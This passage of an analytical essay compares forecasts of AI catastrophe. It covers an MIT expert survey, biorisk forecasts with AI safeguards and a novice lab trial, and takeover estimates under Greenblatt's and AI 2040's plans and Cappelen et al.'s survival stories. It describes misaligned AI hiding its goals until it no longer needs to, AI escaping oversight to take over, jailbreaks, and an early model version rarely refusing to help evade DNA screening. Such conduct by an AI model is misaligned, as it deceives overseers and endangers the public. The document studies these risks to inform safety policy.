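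Part of the fall in the figure for competitive dynamics may come from the definition of the scenario. A race is dangerous because it discourages companies and governments from taking precautions, and Pragmatic Mitigations assumes that they take them. An expert who accepts that assumption has already assumed that the race has eased, so 7% is a reasonable answer, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to ease the race. One panellist thought it would be easy within the industry, where developers could set up a jointly owned insurer to police each other's safety, but was less certain about rivalry between countries.

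Power centralization may have the opposite problem. One expert kept the probabilities for this risk high because "Pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition" and because antitrust moves slowly. If others assumed the same, the 11% reflects the risk that remains after safety measures and is no evidence about what competition law could do. Saeri and colleagues think the risks that stayed high call for competition policy and labour protections as well as technical safeguards. They may be right, but the ratings don't establish this because the researchers never asked which measures would work.

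Environmental harm and inequality also have large causes outside AI, which measures aimed at AI would barely affect. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a forum, the reader Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they wouldn't change much, Grilo suggested, AI may have become associated with dangers it didn't increase.

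### What the mitigations were

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short. They worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts even though not even specialists could judge what it meant in practice. They accept that different experts probably imagined different policies as a result, and the written comments support this.

An expert on dangerous capabilities listed controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reports. A misalignment expert attributed much of the improvement to slower AI progress, a far larger intervention. An expert on cyberattacks expected huge attacks to succeed even with mitigation, and thought the benefit would come from detecting them and rebuilding afterwards, as people do in earthquake zones. Another expert objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody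 cuts costs on nuclear safety.

Compulsory tests and slower progress mainly reduce triggers, while rebuilding reduces vulnerability. The study's averages combine the two effects. For weapons and cyberattacks, a fall from 21% to 12% over five years corresponds to a 46% drop in r × v in the formula from the first section. Triggers might become 46% rarer, each might become 46% less likely to grow into a catastrophe, or both might fall by about a quarter. A government choosing between testing AI models and buying spare transformers for the grid needs to know how much of the drop comes from each.

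Business as Usual also doesn't specify how resilient society is. It holds practices constant, but the same practices may protect society less as AI improves. It also rules out only AI-specific measures, so one expert could assume that hospitals keep buying generators for ordinary reasons while another assumes that they stop. Both scenarios therefore specify a level of effort, and the estimates average over the levels of resilience that might accompany it, whereas some forecasts of biological risk name the exact safeguards.

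### Triggers and preconditions on one list

The 24 risks include both triggers and preconditions. A cyberattack is a trigger, while competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly preconditions, because they do harm mainly by making other things go wrong. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

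Experts handled this differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe releases, citing autonomous weapons as an example. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because other items on the list cover its consequences better. Both approaches are defensible, but the first expert may count an autonomous weapons disaster twice, under governance failure and again under weapons, while someone following the second approach would count it once.

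Adding up the percentages would therefore be a mistake, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. If all 18 described the same catastrophe, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, though they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated. One reason would be a shared precondition, such as a government that responds badly to every kind of crisis. Asking the experts how much one catastrophe raises the chance of another would have helped show how far they think the risks depend on society's general condition.

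### The separate vulnerability ratings

Experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and members of the public affected by AI scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. AI developers typically scored 3 or 4, and the companies that provide computing power and data mostly scored 2. The sectors rated most vulnerable were information, national security and finance.

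Saeri and colleagues never combined these vulnerability ratings with the probabilities, and multiplying the two would give a meaningless estimate. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks at 21% has already considered how well society would cope, so multiplying by a vulnerability rating would count that twice. The ratings also aren't suitable for multiplication, because a sector with a score of 4 isn't twice as likely to fail as one with a score of 2.

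The study also uses "vulnerability" in a different sense, combining how much an actor depends on or interacts with AI systems with how badly a hazard would hurt it. A bank can score 5 because a cyberattack would ruin it, even if the rest of the economy would be barely affected. Forecasting a catastrophe requires estimating the chance that the damage spreads. The study's sectors are too broad for that estimate anyway, because they group electricity companies with shops and warehouses.

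Experts didn't all interpret the definition the same way. One argued that only developers and deployers were exposed to attacks on AI systems, even though the attacks would harm users, and so objected to the high rating most colleagues gave users. Another wrote that governments aren't vulnerable to governance failure because they are responsible for it.

### A question that would combine the two

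A better design would start from a trigger that observers could agree had happened, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power to five million people for more than a day. Experts would estimate how many such attacks to expect by 2030 and, separately, the chance that a given attack leads to a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

They would answer for every combination of two policies. One would act on triggers, say compulsory tests before a developer releases a model. The other would act on preconditions, say crews who can run the grid by hand and two weeks of fuel at every hospital. Experts can picture two weeks of fuel more easily than a score on an index of resilience. To get at causal effects, the question should also state that governments adopt each policy for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI has turned out to be. One expert's answers might look like this (the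 numbers are invented):

| Policies in place | Attacks per year (r) | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe (v) | Chance of catastrophe in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Tests only | 0.3 | 0.08 | 11% |
| Manual control and fuel only | 0.6 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.04 | 6% |

In answer to the MIT question, this expert would give the same fall in risk, from 21% to 11%, with either tests or fuel in mind. Answers to the new question would also show that doing both roughly halves the risk again.

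Experts should estimate v separately for each row, because the triggers that remain may differ from the ones prevented. For example, tests might stop mostly amateurs and leave the most skilled attackers. If v for the remaining attacks rose to 0.12, tests alone would lower the risk only to 16%.

Each expert would also say how likely each combination of policies is and give an overall probability directly. If the weighted average of the four rows didn't match the direct answer, the expert could look for the reason in the next Delphi round.

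This design requires about a dozen answers for each trigger. Saeri and colleagues thought anything finer than their 24 categories would overburden experts in a three-round study, so a panel would have to choose a handful of triggers. Weapons and cyberattacks would be a good first choice because the risk is among the largest and an attack is easy to recognize. The design wouldn't work for environmental harm or inequality, which have no single event to count. For those, a panel would have to estimate how fast conditions are getting worse and at what point the damage becomes catastrophic.

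## Biological risk forecasts that vary AI capability and safeguards separately

The experts in the MIT study had to imagine the mitigations for themselves. A 2025 study of biological risk told forecasters which safeguards to assume, and asked separately about what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

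Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI. One was that by early 2026 an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Another was that AI would enable half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. For that scenario they also gave a forecast with safeguards in place. These are the experts' medians:

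| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza sounds far more dangerous than one in which an AI system gets a high test score, yet its median forecast is lower. Experts may have taken the score as a sign of wider abilities, or the gap may be noise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a panel on cyberattacks could check its answers against decades of incident data. A biological panel has little comparable data because hardly anyone has attempted a sophisticated modern biological attack.

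### What the safeguards act on

One set of safeguards applies to AI models. The law requires the most capable models to be proprietary, which means developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers also protect these models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's rules. The other set applies to synthetic DNA, which companies make from sequences that customers send. Major economies require these companies to check their customers' identities and orders.

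In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about nine tenths of the increase. That fraction slightly overstates the safeguards' effect on the risk AI adds, because checks on DNA orders would also hinder a trained biologist who needs no help from AI. Some of the 0.85 points may come out of the original 0.3%. The safeguards remove 68% of the total 1.25% risk.

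If the trigger is someone setting out to make a dangerous virus with an AI system's help, restrictions on models make the trigger rarer. Screening of DNA orders is a precondition, because it is in place whoever makes the attempt and helps determine whether it succeeds. But if the trigger is the release of a virus, both safeguards act before it and only make it rarer. Vulnerability then depends on how quickly doctors notice the outbreak, how well hospitals cope and how soon a vaccine arrives. The safeguard scenarios don't specify any of these, so the forecasts vary two defences against making a virus and average over the defences against its spread.

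The 0.4% is a forecast for both safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. If they were equally strong and their effects multiplied, either one alone would leave about a third of the increase in risk, for a total risk of about 0.6%. If restricting models added little, screening alone would bring the risk close to 0.4%.

The effects of the two safeguards may not simply multiply. Both may stop the same careless amateurs, in which case the second adds less than multiplication implies. On the other hand, an unrestricted AI system might help a customer get past a DNA company's checks, so restricting models could make screening work better. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), three staff members at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening methods may be inadequate against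 AI agents unless companies update them.

As with other conditional forecasts, the 0.85 points do not isolate the effect of the safeguards. Governments that pass a screening law may also be better prepared in other ways, or may be reacting to a frightening attack.

### A condition met years early

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably also met another condition in the study, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Somebody who accepted the experts' answers would now have to start from the conditional 1.5% instead of the 0.3%.

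Forecasters in a later survey don't seem to have made that change. After August 2025 the institute asked 77 people for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median of 0.3%, the same as before o3's result. Adding the damage criterion should, if anything, have raised the median. The two panels had different members and some of the 77 may not have known about o3, so the medians are only roughly comparable.

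But there is a good reason not to raise the estimate straight to 1.5%, which is an average over every way AI might pass the test. A forecaster who expects AI to pass in 2032 will probably imagine a 2032 system that can do many other things as well. A model that passes in 2025 without those other abilities is less alarming. The early result was a reason to raise the estimate and to find out whether a high score helps anyone in a laboratory.

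### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that together model making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

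Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out that AI cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6, the limits of the 95% confidence interval.

The rest of the data suggests that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most specialized knowledge, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

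The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, so participants, unlike an attacker, did not have to get an order past a DNA company. The classifiers were also off, so the trial comes close to the study's scenario without safeguards. About one in twenty novices finished the core tasks with AI, and those tasks were simpler than making influenza, whereas the 1.25% and 0.4% figures are both based on the assumption that half of non-experts can make influenza. However, attackers might have more than eight weeks and might work in a team.

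### How forecasters predicted the trial and reacted to it

Before the results came out, the institute asked its 77 forecasters, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, to predict them. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

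The institute surveyed the forecasters again three months later, after telling them the results. Most of the 65 who replied had expected AI to help novices much more than it did, but only 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Their answers to hypothetical questions help explain this. The institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models:

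| Success rate with AI in the imagined trial | Median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These three points lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success. Taken literally, this means 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% would remain even if no novice could do the work. That remaining risk could come from trained biologists, states or laboratory accidents (which this survey counted as human-caused), and a trial with novices gives little information about any of them.

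Still, the forecasters changed their estimates less than their hypothetical answers implied. They had expected a 27% success rate with AI, which on this line corresponds to a risk of about 0.7%, yet they gave 0.3%. Part of the gap may come from comparing medians. Seeing the hypothetical results side by side may also have led the forecasters to give more widely separated answers, as it may have done when the institute's other panel considered slow and rapid AI progress. If so, conditional questions like these overstate how much real evidence would change people's estimates.

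The two panels gave encouragingly close forecasts for similar, though not identical, conditions. The 2025 experts gave 1.25% if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, and the later panel gave 1.3% if half of novices succeed in a trial. Both conditions concern what people can do with AI. The forecast based on a test score, which concerns only what the AI can do, has held up less well.

### What later models imply

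The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These predictions could be too low or too high, since forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and then overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

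SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) covers OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. SecureBio also tested whether it would refuse to help people evade DNA screening. An early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported this. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

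This is modest good news about one of the study's safeguards, resistance to misuse, but it has no bearing on the legal requirement that the most capable models be proprietary. A benchmark also doesn't show how many novices would now succeed in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models could greatly improve forecasters' estimates of the current risk, because their risk estimates quadruple when the success rate rises from 5% to 50%.

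### Whether anyone has to screen DNA orders

The study's other safeguard, a legal requirement in major economies, exists only in part so far. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers and orders and report suspicious ones. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

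The rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a serious gap for these forecasts because a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but it isn't required to. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the rules to the whole market. In June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter reported by *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* (*Open Letter*, 2026).

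Rules elsewhere are weaker or unfinished. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes voluntary guidance in the United Kingdom, a stalled bill in New Zealand and no national guidance in China, although some large Chinese suppliers say they screen. The European Union is considering a law that would bind every company selling synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. California already has a law on DNA purchases by its public universities.

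Screening by only some DNA suppliers may not reduce the risk much. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. The attacker also has to know which supplier that is, so IFP thinks screening can work without covering everyone as long as outsiders can't tell who screens. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could reach roughly half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. Orders and suppliers are different measures, but half is well short of 80%, and the new policy doesn't cover the whole American market.

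The 0.4% forecast therefore assumes conditions that don't exist yet. Even the American policy is less lasting than a precondition should be, because a future administration can revise it and the agency that has to test the screening software will do so only if it has the money. Monrad and colleagues, who want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, say they would give screening a lower priority if technical advances undermined it.

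### Righetti's step-by-step estimate

Luca Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, has estimated part of the same risk by breaking it into stages. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities:

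1. the number of people at a given level of training
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would escape being caught or stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the annual chance of an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 0.15% without advanced AI help. In the main AI scenario, an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees become able to make a virus like influenza, and AI also helps plan an attack. The chance then rises to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

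The increase of 0.85 points is close to the 0.95 points in the institute's study. Righetti's total is lower, as expected, because it leaves out states and accidents. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the report draws on forecasting survey data and the institute helped run a forecasting survey for it.

Righetti's two scenarios differ only in the trigger. More people can make a virus, and a larger share of them try, except among the small group with doctorates in laboratory biology. The share caught or stopped stays at about two thirds of those with such doctorates and one third of everyone else. One might expect this share to fall, since the planning help Righetti has in mind includes avoiding the police and getting around DNA screening.

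Righetti holds the public health response fixed. With or without AI, an attack has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people. If the trigger is an attack, vulnerability is 0.2 in both scenarios. Dividing the annual probability of an epidemic by 0.2 gives roughly one attack every 130 years without AI help and one every 20 years with it. Righetti gives the estimates "absent further mitigations", so the 1.0% is a forecast with safeguards held fixed. It is more useful than most because a reader can replace the 20% and recalculate.

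Righetti's range for the chance that the virus takes off is 10% to 40%, and that range alone would put the annual risk with AI between 0.5% and 2%. If faster detection and isolation of cases lowered the chance from 20% to 10%, the risk would halve but would still be more than three times its level without AI. To cancel AI's effect entirely, the chance would have to drop to 3%. That would be hard to achieve through public health measures, especially as the chance also depends on how contagious the virus is.

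Vaccines and hospitals may matter more for the number of deaths, which ranges from 100,000 to 10 million. Halving the deaths from each epidemic would not change the 1.0%, although it would save as many lives on average as halving the number of epidemics. In the institute's study, the same improvement would lower the probability, because some outbreaks would then kill fewer than 100,000 people and no longer count.

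In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, calls DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. A panel could quantify that argument by estimating Righetti's last two quantities twice, once for today's health systems and once for a world that can produce a vaccine within three months of the first case.

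## Takeover estimates that depend on how institutions respond

Righetti's model held the public health response fixed and varied what AI lets people do. Some forecasters of AI takeover have done roughly the opposite, assuming that very capable AI is coming and estimating a separate risk for each way governments and companies might respond.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt ranked second of 413 entries for accuracy in AI forecasting in 2025, though this is only weak evidence about takeover.

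In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI. More political will gives safety researchers more lead time to work before AI becomes too powerful to control.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About ten years of slow, controlled development |
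| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead over competitors, two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Under Plan C, the company rushes to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to hand the safety work to them. Under Plan E, there is so little safety effort to direct that the best use of anyone's time is building political will.

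In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, gave two reasons why time matters so much. A capable AI system with bad goals may hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers can't find every fault by testing. Developers may also have to stop and redo a training run several times on the way to superintelligence, and the delays add up. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough.

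The two extreme estimates, for Plan A and Plan E, are 68 percentage points apart. A forecaster who accepts them and moves ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan A therefore lowers their estimate of the overall risk by 6.8 points, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

The plans are preconditions, but they describe only how hard people try to prevent a takeover, not how well society would withstand an attempt. Two worlds could both follow Plan D even if only one had banks that could run without AI and officials who could shut down a data centre within the hour. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D averages over both. If the trigger is an AI system acting against its operators, most of the gap between 7% and 75% probably comes from differences in how often that happens. The omission of resilience won't matter to forecasters who think no amount of it would stop a superintelligence.

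The gap also may not be entirely an effect of the plans. If governments adopted Plan A because a frightening accident had shown that AI is hard to control, the gap would understate how much the plan helps.

### A weighted average from AI 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this as a recommendation and doesn't predict it. A supplement by Eli Lifland, another co-author, compares the plan with its alternatives. Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports Lifland's median estimates, which assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029, and the range of probabilities that five of the co-authors gave for each plan:

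| Plan | Risk of takeover by misaligned AI (Lifland) | Chance that the plan happens (five co-authors) |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: buy time through domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 75% | 25–50% |

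Weighting the five plans by the middle of each range in the last column, scaled to add up to 100%, gives an average risk of 61%. Any other choice of weights within the ranges gives between 56% and 67%. The result combines Lifland's risk estimates with the group's views on which plan will happen, so it isn't any one person's p(doom). It also leaves out other futures, such as an indefinite halt.

If all these worlds followed Plan A, the risk would be 28%. So about 33 of the 61 percentage points depend on how hard institutions try. The racing worlds alone contribute about half of the total. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the individual figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

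The co-authors still disagree widely when they assume the same plan. Under Plan C, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. That 50-point range is slightly wider than the 47-point gap between Lifland's own estimates for Plans A and D. A single figure for each plan doesn't show whether they disagree about triggers or about vulnerability.

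Lifland's comparison also lists the resources each plan gives to safety work. Plan A provides 200,000 times as much computing power as Plan D and 5,000 times as many researcher-years, nearly all of it for prevention. A few of Plan A's measures would help after something had gone wrong, such as tracking the world's AI chips and building data centres that governments can disable if the agreement collapses. Governments could also take those steps under other plans, so a forecaster could vary them separately from the choice of plan.

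Small differences in how people define a plan also matter. Hamamoto gives Plan A a 3–15% chance, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo told them that even Plan A carries roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, while the co-authors' figures for takeover under Plan A range from 19% to 30%. These figures may all be consistent, because a plan is more likely when defined more loosely and a disaster is less likely when defined more strictly. But multiplying a probability from one set by a risk from the other would mix two different plans.

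### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They consider an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways:

1. Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
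2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore a product, in which each term assumes that the earlier stories have already failed:

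p(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given 1, 2 and 3 failed)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for five imaginary forecasters. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the ones before it fail:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
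| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan puts the four chances of failure at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.216. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold on each story, and these differences multiply to a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction. A sixth forecaster, who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, gets a chance of destruction between 32% and 81% (the paper misprints the lower figure as 24%).

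Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must expect alignment or oversight to work more than 75% of the time. This calculation is a useful check for anyone who finds talk of doom speculative, because the reasons for expecting survival are speculative too. But it doesn't show that 75% is too high.

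The percentages aren't comparable with Greenblatt's. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives, though many forecasters would call that a takeover.

If the trigger is the arrival of an extremely powerful AI system with destructive goals, the first three stories determine whether it happens, and the vulnerability is the failure rate of oversight. The alignment fan gives the trigger a probability of 36% and the vulnerability 60%. The cultural plateau fan gives them 53% and 90%, and the pessimist 73% and 90%. The last two therefore disagree only about the trigger, which is not clear from their totals of 48% and 66% alone.

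None of the four stories describes a society that suffers serious harm and recovers. The closest is a variant in which people escape into space, which Cappelen and colleagues treat as a kind of alignment because the AI systems' goals don't lead them to prevent the escape. Oversight is the story most like resilience, but it means catching a dangerous system before it does irreparable harm.

### Whether humanity would stop AI research

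The cultural plateau depends most directly on institutions. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban: people don't agree that AI threatens their survival, developers and governments want its benefits, and each fears that rivals will continue. The first obstacle may be weakening. Hamamoto reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

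A ban could result from public debate or from AI systems arguing for one, but Cappelen and colleagues focus mostly on accidents. A small accident is likely to happen but unlikely to lead to a ban. A huge one probably would, but it is less likely and might leave too few people to benefit from it. To have much effect, an accident must also be clearly an AI system's fault and hard to prevent with a small technical fix.

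Societies have turned away from some dangerous technologies and kept using others. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and accidents at nuclear plants made new reactors much harder to build. Yet air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars more than a million, and governments have banned neither polluting devices nor cars.

This makes it hard to treat triggers and preconditions as independent. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to halt research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In this story, preventing one trigger leaves society more exposed to the next. They suggest preparing to use accidents, and near misses that harm nobody, to secure bans. They don't conclude that people should let accidents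 happen.

A ban would also have to last. *AI 2040* expresses sympathy for an indefinite halt but says that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. The four-story scheme counts that as a failure, although ten extra years might make alignment much more likely to succeed. Suppose alignment has a 70% chance after a ten-year ban that collapses and a 40% chance if there was never a ban. Someone who thinks a third of the failed-ban worlds had such a ban, and the rest had none, would report 50%. That is the same figure the alignment fan gives, but it averages over a 30-point difference that depends on whether institutions imposed a temporary ban.

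Oversight has to last even longer. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of destruction over a thousand years is 63%. Keeping it below 5% over three thousand years would require an annual risk below about one in 58,000. A risk that keeps falling is much less of a problem. If the 0.1% halved every 50 years, the total chance of destruction over all future time would be 7%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because new AI abilities will sometimes arrive before the safety methods for them.

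### When dividing an estimate makes it larger

When a forecast is split into parts, its total may depend on how the forecaster chose them. The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other group estimated the chance that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations would happen.

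An invasion followed by a suspension of relations can't be likelier than a suspension alone, because the first outcome includes the second. Yet people's estimates averaged 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine. The same pattern appeared in the AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate doubled when the question gave people's inability to control AI as the cause of extinction.

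Leaving causes out has the opposite effect. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. They asked people why a car might fail to start. People who saw a full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, including the starting and ignition systems, that share rose to only 14%, though it should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes. Experienced mechanics underestimated the missing causes too. People also gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

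In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A divides into A₁ and A₂, the support for A, s(A), is usually less than s(A₁) + s(A₂), because spelling out the cases reminds people of possibilities and makes each more vivid. In one experiment, students estimated that 58% of US deaths come from natural causes, while other students' estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

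The theory implies that an estimate of doom will rise if someone lists specific ways doom could happen, and fall if someone lists specific ways to survive. Suppose a forecaster gives doom a support of 1 and survival a support of 9, which makes the probability of doom 10%. If listing three ways to be destroyed raises the support for doom to 1.8, the probability rises to 17%. If listing four ways to survive instead doubles the support for survival to 18, the probability falls to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues wanted survival stories to put the burden of proof on optimists, but by this reasoning, reading four such stories could also make people more optimistic.

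### When multiplying makes it smaller

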